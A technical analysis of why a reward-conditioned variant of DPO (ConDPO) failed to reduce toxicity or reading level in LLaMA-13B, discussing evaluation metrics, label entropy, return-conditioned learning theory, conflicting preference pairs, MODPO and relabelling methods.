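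Longer responses may explain some of the deterioration, since they have more room for something offensive. On LLaMA-13B, the DPO model's responses were on average more than three times as long as the chosen ones. In one example, a user asks for help finding an online terrorist forum, and the DPO model offers a long list, then continues the conversation by itself, inventing and answering the user's next questions. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw the same kind of rambling in DPO models that had skipped SFT. The ConDPO results don't include response lengths, so it is unclear whether conditioning affected the rambling.

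The scores did contain information a model could learn from. Badrinath and colleagues used the same composite reward in their own method, which adds a reward-weighted imitation loss to DPO, and reached a violation rate of 27.0% and a readability reward of 0.43. They suspect that ConDPO failed because unsafe responses were rare in the data and because annotators sometimes preferred the less safe or less readable response.

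### What does a violation rate of 51.5% mean?

The violation rate only compares the model's responses with the chosen responses, so it doesn't mean that half of the model's responses were toxic. The 51 or so prompts are each scored in six categories, which gives about 300 comparisons. A comparison counts as a violation if the model's response has a probability of belonging to the category that is more than 0.001 higher than the chosen response's. For example, if the chosen response has a 0.1% probability of being an insult and the model's response has 0.4%, that is a violation, even though few readers would find either one insulting. But an abusive response is not a violation if the chosen response was even more abusive.

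If two people wrote equally polite responses, each would score worse than the other in somewhat less than half of the categories, because near-ties don't count. ConDPO's 51.5% therefore suggests that on these prompts it was about as toxic as the responses annotators preferred, or slightly more so. The rate measures how often the model did worse, not by how much.

The violation rate also depends heavily on how one counts violations. In the first version of the paper, Badrinath and colleagues used only the 5% most toxic prompts, and DPO on LLaMA-13B had a violation rate of 17.5%. Its win rate was 36.1% in both versions, so the model was probably the same. Another table gives DPO a rate of 3.13% over all 512 prompts. That can't be the same measure as the 50.2% above, because a 50.2% rate on a tenth of the prompts would make the overall rate at least 5%. A higher threshold might explain the gap,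 since the researchers used a threshold of 0.1 for some other comparisons, which they describe as "significantly more unsafe". DPO did worse than SFT under all three counts, so that finding looks fairly solid, but there is only one count for ConDPO.

The margin of five points is probably too narrow. It is roughly what 300 independent comparisons would give, but the six scores for each response are closely related, since a threat or an insult is usually toxic as well. If the scores always rose and fell together, 51 prompts would give a margin of about 14 points. Conditioning could therefore have moderately raised or lowered toxicity without anyone noticing. The readability result is much more reliable because it uses ten times as many prompts.

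Toxic-bert could easily miss polite but dangerous advice, because its model card, *toxic bert*, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that might make someone leave a discussion. When a user asked how to break a Ferris wheel so that everyone falls off, the DPO model cheerfully suggested drones and a strong magnet, an answer the classifier might not rate as very toxic. So the ConDPO result mostly concerns abusive language, and only GPT-4's overall judgment could have detected harmful advice. The categories themselves are also in some doubt, because the model card lists severe toxicity for the original toxic-comment challenge, whereas Badrinath and colleagues list sexually explicit material.

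### Conditioning on what annotators preferred

Badrinath and colleagues also evaluated conditional SFT using only the preference pairs for labels, marking chosen responses "good" and rejected ones "bad". They tested five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. On the most unsafe prompts, the relative violation rate averaged 36.6% for conditional SFT and 36.2% for ordinary SFT. Conditioning on preference did not improve safety on average, but it avoided the damage that DPO did.

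The results behind these averages varied by model. In the first version of the paper, with the 5% most toxic prompts, conditional SFT halved the violation rate of the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, from 22.8% to 11.1%. Both LLaMA models had higher violation rates with conditional SFT than with ordinary SFT (17.5% against 14.8% at 7 billion parameters, and 18.0% against 12.2% at 13 billion), but the margins of error were 4 to 6 points, so these differences could be noise. Conditional SFT did slightly better on reading level, with an average of 23% of responses above ninth-grade level, compared with 25% for SFT and 31% for DPO.

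The successful toxicity experiments combined a toxicity label with an imitation loss, and conditional SFT and ConDPO each lack one of these. Korbak and colleagues, for example, labelled their text with a toxicity score and trained the model to imitate it under that label. Conditional SFT on preference pairs uses the imitation loss, but its label doesn't measure toxicity. ConDPO's label does, but its loss compares two responses and always favours the one annotators chose. The natural next experiment would be to run conditional SFT on these same pairs with the composite reward as the label. If that worked, the DPO loss would be the likely cause of ConDPO's failure. If it failed too, the cause would more likely be the data or the composite reward.

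Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier compared conditional SFT with DPO on the same three collections. Conditional SFT did not beat DPO or an offline variant of PPO at any model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. No method improved much on SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their measure was also a GPT-4 win rate that combined helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, so a model could score well without becoming less toxic.

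The two papers disagree about DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B with DPO at least matched the responses it was compared with, a win rate of about 50% or more. Badrinath and colleagues measured a win rate of 36.1%, below the 41.2% for conditional SFT, even though they took their DPO and conditional SFT models from Ethayarajh and colleagues and say they could replicate the earlier DPO results.

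The results may differ because the two teams used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge. The judge's instructions matter too. When Badrinath and colleagues switched to the prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard evaluation framework, DPO won 58.1% of comparisons and their own DPO-based method won only 48.9%, reversing their earlier result. Across the methods they tested this way, the correlation between average response length and win rate was 0.90. AlpacaEval's judge apparently rated long answers higher, while in their own prompt they had instructed GPT-4 not to reward unnecessary length.

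Another possibility is that this comparison used an unusually bad DPO model. Its long responses resemble those that Ethayarajh and colleagues saw when they left out SFT, although Badrinath and colleagues describe SFT as a step before preference training. If so, ConDPO may have the same flaw, because it used the same settings. A better DPO model might respond more to a target reward.

### How far does the result generalize?

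The experiment by Badrinath and colleagues covers one model, one dataset mixture and one target, 1.0. The results can't distinguish a model whose outputs don't depend on the target from one that has learned what 0.6 and 0.9 mean but has not clearly learned what 1.0 means, because both would give results like DPO's in the table.

They also had little reason to get the best out of ConDPO, because it competed with their own method, though this doesn't mean they treated it unfairly. Their experience with MODPO shows how much the effort put into a baseline can matter. In the first version of the paper, MODPO's training seemed to diverge, the model wrote only in German, and its win rate was zero. In the later version, after some tuning, the win rate was 38.8%. For ConDPO they kept DPO's settings, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a single pass through the data, so LLaMA-13B had only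 that pass to learn what the number in the prompt meant. More training or a higher learning rate might have helped.

Badrinath and colleagues used the same classifier and readability measure to label the training data and to evaluate the results. This usually inflates a method's scores, because a model can learn the scorer's quirks without really improving. ConDPO did no better than DPO even with this advantage, which makes the failure more convincing.

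The effect on newer models is harder to predict. Badrinath and colleagues deliberately avoided models such as LLaMA 3 because their developers had already put considerable work into safety, which left less to improve. A model from 2025 or 2026 would probably write less abusive text to begin with, so any effect of conditioning would be harder to detect. It would also be much better than LLaMA-13B at following written instructions, so a score in its prompt might influence its output more.

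## Do the training data show the model what a high score requires?

Badrinath and colleagues suspect that ConDPO failed partly because unsafe responses were too rare in its training data. Their classifier flagged fewer than 5% of training responses as unsafe, but they did not test whether changing that share affected the results. Rarity could explain some of the failure on safety, but not the failure on readability, because every response has a reading level. The explanation also fits poorly with the success of conditional pretraining, which used equally imbalanced labels.

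Other methods trained on the same scores give mixed evidence. Adding the composite reward to an offline variant of PPO raised LLaMA-13B's readability reward from 0.39 to 0.47 but lowered its violation rate only from 30.1% to 28.0%, which is within the margin of error. This would be expected if the safety signal were too sparse to learn from. But the violation rate fell from 44.7% to 23.8% when Badrinath and colleagues used their own method to add the same reward to KTO, another preference-training method. Their method's imitation loss may account for part of the drop, since plain SFT had a violation rate of 34.9%.

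### Few bad examples or few good ones

Rarity can cause two problems. The label carries little information if almost all responses get the same one, and the model has little to imitate if few responses get the label that the user will later request. A shortage of unsafe responses causes only the first problem. Safe responses made up more than 95% of ConDPO's data, so the model had plenty to imitate.

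Entropy measures how much information a label can carry. For a label that takes each value $i$ with probability $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A label that is "unsafe" 5% of the time and "safe" 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split and 2.32 bits for Quark's five equal groups. In imitation training, knowing the label can lower the average loss on a response by no more than the label's entropy. A 100-token response has a loss of 300 bits at a perplexity of 8, so a reduction of 0.29 bits is about a thousandth of the total. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly to learn what the label means.

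A weak incentive can still be enough if there are many examples. The researchers tracked one method over its first 100,000 training examples, so the dataset was at least that large. If 4% of those responses were unsafe, they would include 4,000 unsafe examples. Pretrained models can often learn to recognize insults from far fewer, especially since their pretraining data already contains plenty of insults from the web.

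### A school grade is worth one point of toxicity

ConDPO's label was not a simple safe-or-unsafe tag but the composite reward, rounded to two decimals. For a completely clean response between grades 4 and 9, the formula simplifies to

$$R = 0.95 + 0.01\,(9-g)$$

so each grade moves the label by 0.01, the smallest step it can show. An increase of about one percentage point in the worst toxicity probability has the same effect.

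| Response | Worst toxicity probability | Grade | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but hard to read | 0 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Clean, moderately easy | 0 | 7 | 0.97 |
| Clean and easy | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Slightly suspect, easy | 0.05 | 4 | 0.9525 |
| Abusive, easy | 0.90 | 4 | 0.145 |

The clean response at grade 10 and the slightly suspect one at grade 4 both get the label 0.95 after rounding, so the label doesn't distinguish difficult text from slightly rude text. Clean responses share six labels, from 0.95 to 1.00, and most of the training data probably falls in or near that range. Abusive responses get clearly lower labels, but they are rare.

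Differences in reading level were common but showed only in the label's last digits. If the six labels were equally frequent, they would carry 2.58 bits of information, all about readability. A clean response had to be at about grade 4.5 or lower to get 1.00. One with ConDPO's average readability reward of 0.28 would still have got 0.96, so a large miss on reading level lowered the composite score only slightly.

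The results for SFT suggest that reading levels in the training data varied widely. LLaMA-13B's responses after SFT averaged grade 7.55. If all of them had been at that grade, the readability reward would have been 0.29, but the actual average was 0.48. The reward stops falling at grade 9, so a response far above that grade raises the average grade but gets the same reward as one at grade 9. The gap in reward therefore means that some responses were well above grade 9 and many others were fairly easy. SFT imitates the training responses, so their reading levels probably varied in a similar way.

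Rounding also hid some of the toxicity differences that the evaluation counted. An increase in toxicity probability just large enough to count as a violation changes the composite reward by only about a tenth of a rounding step. At grade 4, responses with toxicity probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004 both get a perfect 1.00, but the more toxic one counts as a violation when the evaluation compares the two. Even a model that had learned the labels perfectly could therefore have produced some violations of this kind.

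### What the theory says about rare targets

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when an agent that imitates labelled experience achieves the score it is asked for. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, its shortfall has the limit

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $f(s_1)$ is the target at the start and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average score that the conditioned agent gets. The coverage $\alpha_f$ is the lowest probability, over all starting situations, that the behaviour in the data earns exactly the target. The randomness $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action has a different result from its usual one. $H$ is now the number of steps, not entropy. The theorem also requires the agent to subtract each reward from its target as it goes along.

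If a whole response counts as one action, $H$ is 1 and there is nothing to subtract. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the randomness is 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.04 with 50% coverage and 0.22 with 5% coverage. With 1% coverage the limit is 1.02, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. If the randomness is zero, the shortfall is zero at any coverage above zero. ConDPO's classifier and readability formula always give the same text the same score, so a rare target would have done no harm if the model had imitated its data perfectly.

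Limited data change this. For an agent that has learned imperfectly, the additional loss is at most

$$\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

where $L$ measures how far the learned behaviour is from the true conditional behaviour, averaged over all labels. $C_f$ allows for situations that come up more often in use than in the data, and it equals 1 for single responses to the same kinds of prompts. Coverage of 5% multiplies the limit by 20. The reason is that a model can be badly wrong about a rare label without raising its average training loss by much.

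More data helps slowly, because the part of the limit that depends on the number of examples $N$ shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$. If coverage halves, making up for it takes 16 times as much data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fourth root is the best possible rate. These are worst-case limits for imitation training, whereas ConDPO's loss compares two responses, so they show why rare targets are risky but can't predict ConDPO's results. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) continues the research on such guarantees.

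The theorem requires coverage in every situation, which for text means for every prompt. In one prompt from the evaluation set, an aerospace engineer asked whether graduate school would give his career more purpose. Very few people would answer him at a fourth-grade reading level. A dataset could contain thousands of responses labelled 1.00, nearly all of them to simple questions, and still not show the model what a 1.00 response to his question looks like. The label would then mostly reflect the type of question, which is already clear from the prompt.

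Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Quark ranks all responses together, but they found it crucial to rank the summaries of each post separately. They generated 96 summaries for each post, divided them into five groups by score and trained on two from each group, so the training data included both good and bad summaries of the same post. Trained this way, both Quark and ALT got higher average scores from the reward model than PPO (3.52 and 3.58 against 3.38), with about a sixth as many training prompts.

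Scoring long sequences as a whole can require an enormous amount of data. In an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent first chooses between a good branch and a bad one. In the good branch, the right action earns 1 point, but the agent that produced the data took it only 10% of the time. In the bad branch, the right action earns half a point, and that agent took it half the time. Reaching 3 points takes three right actions in the good branch or six in the bad one, and the six are about 16 times as likely. So asking for 3 points steers the agent into the bad branch. Only a target too high for the bad branch would steer it away, and with 20 steps, fewer than one in ten billion recorded episodes would reach such a target.

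They also tested the idea on a simulated point that had to find a goal in the middle of a plane. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recorded path had a positive total reward, and neither of the return-conditioned methods learned to get one. Both did well when the reward rose gradually near the goal. High scores were rare in this experiment, whereas low scores were rare in ConDPO's safety data. The experiment is therefore a better parallel for readability than for safety, because a perfect readability score required unusually simple text.

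### Good scores by luck

The theory's other condition, low randomness, matters because a bad choice sometimes turns out well. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with three actions that appear equally often in the data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but loses so much the rest of the time that it averages −2.5. The third never gives exactly 1. An agent asked for a reward of 1 imitates every case that received 1, and a third of those were lucky gambles. It averages $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) = -0.17$, although it could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the cases with a reward of 1 never include the losing gambles.

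Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such an agent reliably achieves a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome adds no information about chance events in the environment once the agent's actions are known. To fix this, they group episodes by what the agent did and label each episode with its group's average return. The best result rose from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

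How much of this applies to text depends on where the randomness comes from. When a model writes a token, the next state is the text so far plus that token, so luck plays no part while it writes a single response. Conversation, an example Paster and colleagues give, does involve luck because the user's replies are unpredictable. Scores can be random too. Two people may rate the same reply differently, and a curt reply scored by a generous rater becomes an example of excellent work. Developers can reduce this randomness by labeling each response with the average of several ratings.

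Luck of this kind can't explain ConDPO's failure, because its scores were not random. They could still be wrong, and averaging does not remove an error that a classifier makes every time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the classifier misses 10 of them. It labels 960 replies clean, and about 1% of those are harmful. A model that perfectly imitates the replies labeled clean will write harmful replies at the same rate, and an evaluation with the same classifier would find none of them.

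### Asking for more than the data contain

If no training response has the requested score, the data do not determine what the model should write. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the conditioning formula for continuous scores, in which the weight on each action is a ratio of two probability densities. If the score never occurs in a situation, both densities are zero and the ratio is undefined. A neural network will still produce an output, but which one depends on how the network generalizes. The Decision Transformer exceeded its best recorded episode on Seaquest, so networks sometimes generalize in the desired direction.

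Reward targets can also fail within the range of the training data. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated walker on a mixture of medium and expert runs. The agent scored about 70 when the target was 100 and about 105 when the target was 110. Its scores clustered around the medium and expert levels whatever the target was. A language model whose training examples cluster around a few reward labels might similarly produce the same kind of text for several different targets.

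A target reward that the training data poorly support can be worse than no target. On a set of robot kitchen tasks, Emmons and colleagues found that plain imitation scored 51.5 on average and reward conditioning scored 1.0. Conditioning on a state in which the robot had finished every task scored 54.0. The target reward was 110 on a scale where expert performance is 100, so it may have been higher than any reward in the data, though the researchers did not test whether this caused the low score. They had chosen the target for each task by trying out values between 40 and 110. They wrote that choosing a target from recorded data alone was an important open problem.

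ConDPO's target was 1.0, the maximum reward, so it could not lie above the scale. Badrinath and colleagues don't report how many responses earned that label, so we can't tell whether the model had only a few examples to learn from. They also didn't try lower targets. A clean response at grade 6 earns 0.98. The training data probably contained more examples with that score, and grade 6 would still have been an improvement on ConDPO's reading level.

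Newer work does not fill this gap. Nauman and colleagues found that learning can become difficult when rewards differ greatly in scale, and that certain designs of the network that estimates future reward particularly help their method, but their agents receive no target score. Earlier, Emmons and colleagues needed larger networks than usual because a conditioned agent has to learn how to behave under every label, including the bad ones, but LLaMA-13B was surely large enough to represent six labels.

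### Five percent was enough in pretraining

In the conditional pretraining experiment by Korbak, Shi and colleagues, only about 5% of sentences had the good tag. The tag's entropy is 0.29 bits, the same as for a label with 5% unsafe responses, because entropy doesn't depend on which value is rare. The good tag was also the target, so a smaller share of their training data showed the target than in ConDPO's case for safety. Yet average toxicity fell by 92% when they used the good tag. A lopsided label and a rare target are therefore not enough to make conditioning fail.

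The amount of data was part of the difference. If good sentences were of average length, the model had about 165 million tokens to imitate, which is 5% of 3.3 billion. Every sentence also had a tag, so the model got up to 0.29 bits every few dozen tokens instead of once per response. The tag depended only on toxicity, so how easy a sentence was to read did not affect its tag.

ConDPO had less data and a label that mixed two qualities, so rarity may have hurt it more. Training ConDPO with readability as the only reward would be a useful test. Each grade between 4 and 9 would then change the label by 0.20 instead of 0.01, and the data would have plenty of variation. Badrinath and colleagues did this with their own method, and the average reading level fell to grade 7.0, compared with 9.2 for KTO alone. If ConDPO's reading level still didn't change with the target, the cause would have to be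 something other than rare insults or labels that barely change between grades, most likely the way its loss uses preference pairs.

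## What happens when the preferred response is the less safe or less readable one?

DPO makes the response that annotators chose more likely, even if it is ruder or harder to read than the one they rejected. Badrinath and colleagues suspect that such pairs also contributed to ConDPO's failure. In their data, the chosen response was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs and less safe in 22.2%. These conflicts could well have kept the reading level high, but they are a weaker explanation for the toxicity. Their effect also depends on which score accompanies each response in training, and with suitable labels a model can even learn what the target means from conflicting pairs.

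### How serious are the conflicts?

The annotators' choices were almost unrelated to reading level, but slightly favoured harder text. The chosen response was the easier one in 45.9% of pairs, or fewer if some were tied. When one user in the evaluation set asked why they felt sleepy after eating, the chosen answer used the word "postprandial". Annotators may pick such an answer because it sounds well informed, even if they never think about reading level.

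The safety figure is less worrying than it looks because it counts every pair in which the chosen response scored as less safe by more than 0.001, the same small tolerance as in the violation rate. The classifier flagged fewer than 5% of all responses as unsafe, so even if every flagged response were a chosen one, fewer than 10% of pairs would have an unsafe chosen response. In more than half of the conflicting pairs, then, the classifier rated the chosen response as less safe than the rejected one but still safe. Many of these differences would disappear when ConDPO rounds its scores to two decimals.

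Preference sometimes does conflict with safety or readability. When a user in the OpenAssistant data asked for the worst profane words, the chosen response was a rant about human stupidity. Badrinath and colleagues ask whether a model should supply the profanity the user wants or refuse, and what a developer should do when the chosen response is poor. A developer can't answer these questions from a label that only ranks two responses.

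They also argue that pairs are an inefficient way to convey a full ranking. Sorting 1,000 responses to one prompt by comparing two at a time can take about 8,500 comparisons, whereas 1,000 scores would be enough. Collecting more pairs wouldn't resolve a conflict, though, because annotators would still rank responses by their own criteria.

### One conflicting pair in ConDPO

Badrinath and colleagues write that they added the reward "of the corresponding generation" to the prompt and otherwise trained exactly as in DPO. But a DPO pair has two responses to one prompt, so either each response had its own score in front of it or both had the chosen response's score. The paper is unclear about which. The wording slightly favours separate scores, as does the earlier method they followed, in which Korbak and colleagues' tags always described the text that came next. The paper also contains no gradient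 analysis of ConDPO, so the analysis of both versions below is not a reported finding.

Take a pair of clean responses. Annotators chose the one at grade 9, which has a composite reward of 0.95, and rejected the one at grade 4, which has 1.00. DPO changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_l)-\Delta(y_w)]\big)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\Big)$$

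where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction that most increases the quantity after it. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the pair's weight, which is 0.5 at the start of training. The bracket always raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one.

With separate scores, this step raises the probability of the hard grade-9 response under the label 0.95 and lowers that of the easy grade-4 response under the label 1.00. ConDPO used the label 1.00 at test time, so training on this pair makes a perfect response less likely when someone asks for one. Suppose the model, when asked for 1.00, gives the easy response 20% of the time, the hard one 40% and something else 40%. If training halves the probability of the easy response and the others keep their proportions, the probability of the hard response rises to 45%.

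Other pairs have the opposite effect, because annotators sometimes chose the response that scored 1.00. From all the pairs, the model learns which perfect-scoring responses annotators liked. No pair puts a hard-to-read response under the label 1.00, so the loss cannot directly train the model to treat such a response as wrong for that label.

Separate scores also break the step in DPO's derivation in which the prompt-dependent term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues write this term as $\beta \log Z(x)$, where

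$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

When the prompt includes a score, the normalizing term is $Z(x, 0.95)$ for the chosen response and $Z(x, 1.00)$ for the rejected one. The comparison should include $\beta \log Z(x,0.95) - \beta \log Z(x,1.00)$, but the DPO loss omits it.

The two constants are equal if the number changes neither the reference model's output nor the reward. Annotators never saw the numbers, and the numbers might well have no effect on a reference model that had never trained on them. But in that case the number doesn't affect the ideal solution either. A response's score adds no information beyond the response itself, so it doesn't help predict which of the two responses annotators chose, and an ordinary DPO model already has the lowest possible average loss. This version of ConDPO should therefore behave much like DPO, as it did in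 the experiment.

With a shared score, both responses instead have the label 0.95, so the constant cancels. Training on the pair makes the hard-to-read response more likely and the easy one less likely under a label that fits the hard-to-read response. The pair has no direct effect under 1.00, because the only pairs with that label are those whose chosen response scored 1.00. The rejected response in those pairs can't have scored higher, so no pair conflicts with the target of 1.00 used at test.

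The shared score also reveals which response annotators chose, because when the two responses have different scores, the chosen one is always the one that matches the label. A model can lower its loss by learning what annotators generally like, but it can lower it further by matching responses to the label. Conflicting pairs, in which annotators chose the lower-scoring response, are essential for this. If annotators had always chosen the higher-scoring response, the model could fit every pair by preferring the higher score, without using the label.

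If Badrinath and colleagues used separate scores, the way they attached them could explain the failure even without rare insults. If they used shared scores, conflicting labels are a poor explanation, and the tiny differences between labels and the single pass through the data are more likely causes.

### Does the same problem affect MODPO?

Badrinath and colleagues did analyse the gradient of MODPO, the version of DPO with auxiliary rewards in its loss. They use it to argue that methods based on pairs break down when the auxiliary reward disagrees with annotators. In MODPO, the weight on a pair is

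$$\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w) - \big[R(y_l) - R(y_w)\big]\Big)$$

where $\hat r = \beta\Delta$ is the reward implied by the model's own probabilities and $R$ is the auxiliary reward. The gap in square brackets is the auxiliary margin. As in DPO, the weight multiplies a term that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one.

Each pair's weight is a logistic function, which is never negative, so no pair can push the model towards its rejected response, even if that response is far safer. When the rejected response has a much higher auxiliary reward, the weight approaches zero and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. At the start of training, the weight is 0.12 if the rejected response's auxiliary reward is higher by 2, and 0.007 if it is higher by 5.

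Both steps are correct for a single pair. But the conclusion that learning "degenerates completely" doesn't follow for a dataset in which annotators disagree. Let a share $p$ of them choose response A and the rest choose response B, so that both orders occur. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(u-m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(m-u), \qquad u=\hat r(A)-\hat r(B),\quad m=R(A)-R(B)$$

and it is lowest when

$$u = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + m$$

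Training combines the annotators' preference and the auxiliary reward by adding them, which is what a developer would want. If B's auxiliary reward exceeds A's by enough, $u$ is negative and training favours B, although most annotators rejected it. This happens because the pairs in which annotators chose B get high weights, as B also has the higher auxiliary reward.

In the following invented cases, A is hard to read and B is easy.

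| Annotators choosing A | Auxiliary advantage of B | $u$ at the lowest loss | Response that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.1% | 0.05 | 0.11 | A, hard |
| 54.1% | 1 | −0.84 | B, easy |
| 90% | 1 | 1.20 | A, hard |
| 90% | 3 | −0.80 | B, easy |
| 100% | any | no finite value | A, hard |

The argument holds in the last row, where annotators are unanimous. The loss then keeps falling as $u$ grows, and the auxiliary reward can only slow that growth. Preference datasets usually contain each pair once, so the choice for any one pair looks unanimous. But a network also learns from similar pairs, and annotators preferred the more readable and the less readable response almost equally often.

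*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced MODPO and describes it as theoretically equivalent to RLHF with several objectives. The formula for $u$ agrees with that, so the two papers are compatible. One describes the ideal solution for a whole population of choices, and the other a single training step.

The table's first row suggests a simpler reason why MODPO's reading level was no better than DPO's. Readability can change the margin by at most 0.05, less than a third of what it would take to outweigh the annotators' slight lean towards hard text. If this is the reason, developers could fix the problem by giving readability more weight, although Badrinath and colleagues report no such test for MODPO.

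### Let the target decide which response wins

Relabelling removes the conflict by making the preferred response depend on the target. Zhang and colleagues proposed it because they saw two faults in ordinary DPO. If a judge gives two responses 9 and 8 out of 10, the ideal model under DPO for that pair always writes the first, so it unlearns the second, which is also good. And if responses that scored 9 and 1 both beat a response that scored 0, DPO treats both winners alike, so the model may write the one that scored 1.

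A test for unlearning in Qwen2-7B-Instruct used held-out responses that had lost their comparison despite scoring at least 5. DPO made these responses much less likely. Relabelling reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. The readable response in the ConDPO example is also a good answer that training makes less likely because it lost.

Relabelling marks the hard response as preferred when the target is 0.95 and the easy response as preferred when the target is 1.00, regardless of which one annotators preferred. The two responses in a pair always have the same target, so the constant in DPO's derivation cancels.

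| Method | Effect of the pair under 0.95 | Effect of the pair under 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| ConDPO with separate scores | Raises the hard response | Lowers the easy response |
| ConDPO with a shared score | Raises the hard response, lowers the easy one | None |
| Relabelling | Raises the hard response, lowers the easy one | Raises the easy response, lowers the hard one |

Apart from the reversal, ConDPO kept the main steps of this method: the score in the prompt, the DPO loss and the highest possible target at test time. But people chose the preferred responses in ConDPO's data, so the chosen response can score lower than the rejected one. This can't happen in Zhang and colleagues' data, where the judge's score determines which response is chosen.

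Relabelling worked well on helpfulness benchmarks. The training data were UltraFeedback responses, which GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. The relabelled models were given a target score of 10.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After DPO with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% |
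| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% |

Qwen2 still reached a 29.6% win rate when the researchers relabelled only half of the pairs and discarded the rest, which kept the dataset at its original size, so the extra training examples don't explain the gain. Its win rate also fell to 28.7% with a target reward of 8 and to 25.6% with a target of 6, so the number in the prompt affected the output. Relabelling changed the average score on six academic tests by less than a point compared with DPO.

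None of these evaluations measured toxicity or reading level. In AlpacaEval and the two similar benchmarks, a strong language model judges which answers are better, and the academic tests cover subjects such as mathematics, science and truthfulness. A model could improve on all of them and still write at a university level. There is therefore good evidence that relabelling improves overall quality, but none yet that it improves toxicity or reading level, where ConDPO failed.

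Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant without the reversal, which gives both responses the chosen response's score. This is the shared-score version of ConDPO, but with scores that agree with the preferences. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, which a separate reward model had ranked. With a weak reward model, the adjusted win rate was 41.8% for DPO, 44.7% for the variant and 48.2% for full relabelling. With a much stronger reward model, the variant raised the adjusted win rate from 42.3% to 48.7%. So conditioning can help without the reversal, and the reversal seems to matter most when the rankings are unreliable.

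Relabelling ConDPO's data would make the annotators' choices irrelevant. Each pair would appear once in each order, and the target alone would determine which response wins. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels throughout the dataset would therefore leave the training examples unchanged. This does no harm when the score already measures overall quality, but the composite reward measures only safety and reading level. A model trained to match it could learn to write answers that are polite and simple but useless.

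One remedy is to turn the annotators' choices into a score as well, which a developer could put in the prompt next to the scores for safety and readability. Zhang and colleagues did something similar. They trained a model with ordinary DPO, used its implied reward $\hat r$ to score every response, and relabelled the pairs with those scores. With these scores, Qwen2 reached 32.6%, slightly better than with GPT-4's.

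### A separate outcome for each reward

In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) keep the human choice as one of several conditions. Their method, Multi Reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), is for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It has not been shown to work on text.

MCDPO uses a list rather than a score to record whether an image won, lost or tied against its partner on each reward. The list has one entry for the human choice and four for automatic scores of beauty, fit with the prompt and overall quality. If people preferred the image that scored lower on beauty, it has a win for the human choice and a loss for beauty. Each pair also appears in the opposite order, with every win and loss reversed. The same list applies to both images in a comparison, so the constant cancels here too.

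In the ConDPO example, the hard response would be labeled "preference: win, safety: tie, readability: loss", and the easy response would have the reverse. When using the trained model, the developer would ask for a win on all three. Neither response fits that request, so the model has to combine what it has learned about each entry.

To test whether a model can do this, Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on conflicting pairs alone. They compared its images with the original model's on six automatic measures, four of which were also training rewards. The figures are average win rates for models trained on the same amount of data.

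| Training pairs | DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Conflicting pairs only | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| Pairs without conflicts | 78.7% | not reported |

The MCDPO model trained on conflicting pairs had never seen a list with a win in every entry, yet it did well when given such a list. Training on the same pairs made the DPO model worse. On pairs where people had chosen the less beautiful image, the reward implied by the DPO model ranked the more beautiful one higher only about 35% of the time. These results suggest that conflicting labels can damage an ordinary preference-trained model and that a suitable condition can make the same pairs useful.

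They also suggest that comparing two responses is not a problem in itself. When the researchers trained the full model to imitate preferred images under the same lists, without any comparisons, it averaged 73.2%, well below MCDPO. But performance fell sharply without a short imitation stage before the comparisons, because the newly added parts of the network had no effect on the output until they had learned what the lists meant. ConDPO's description mentions no such stage, so LLaMA-13B may have had to learn the meaning of the score from the DPO loss alone.

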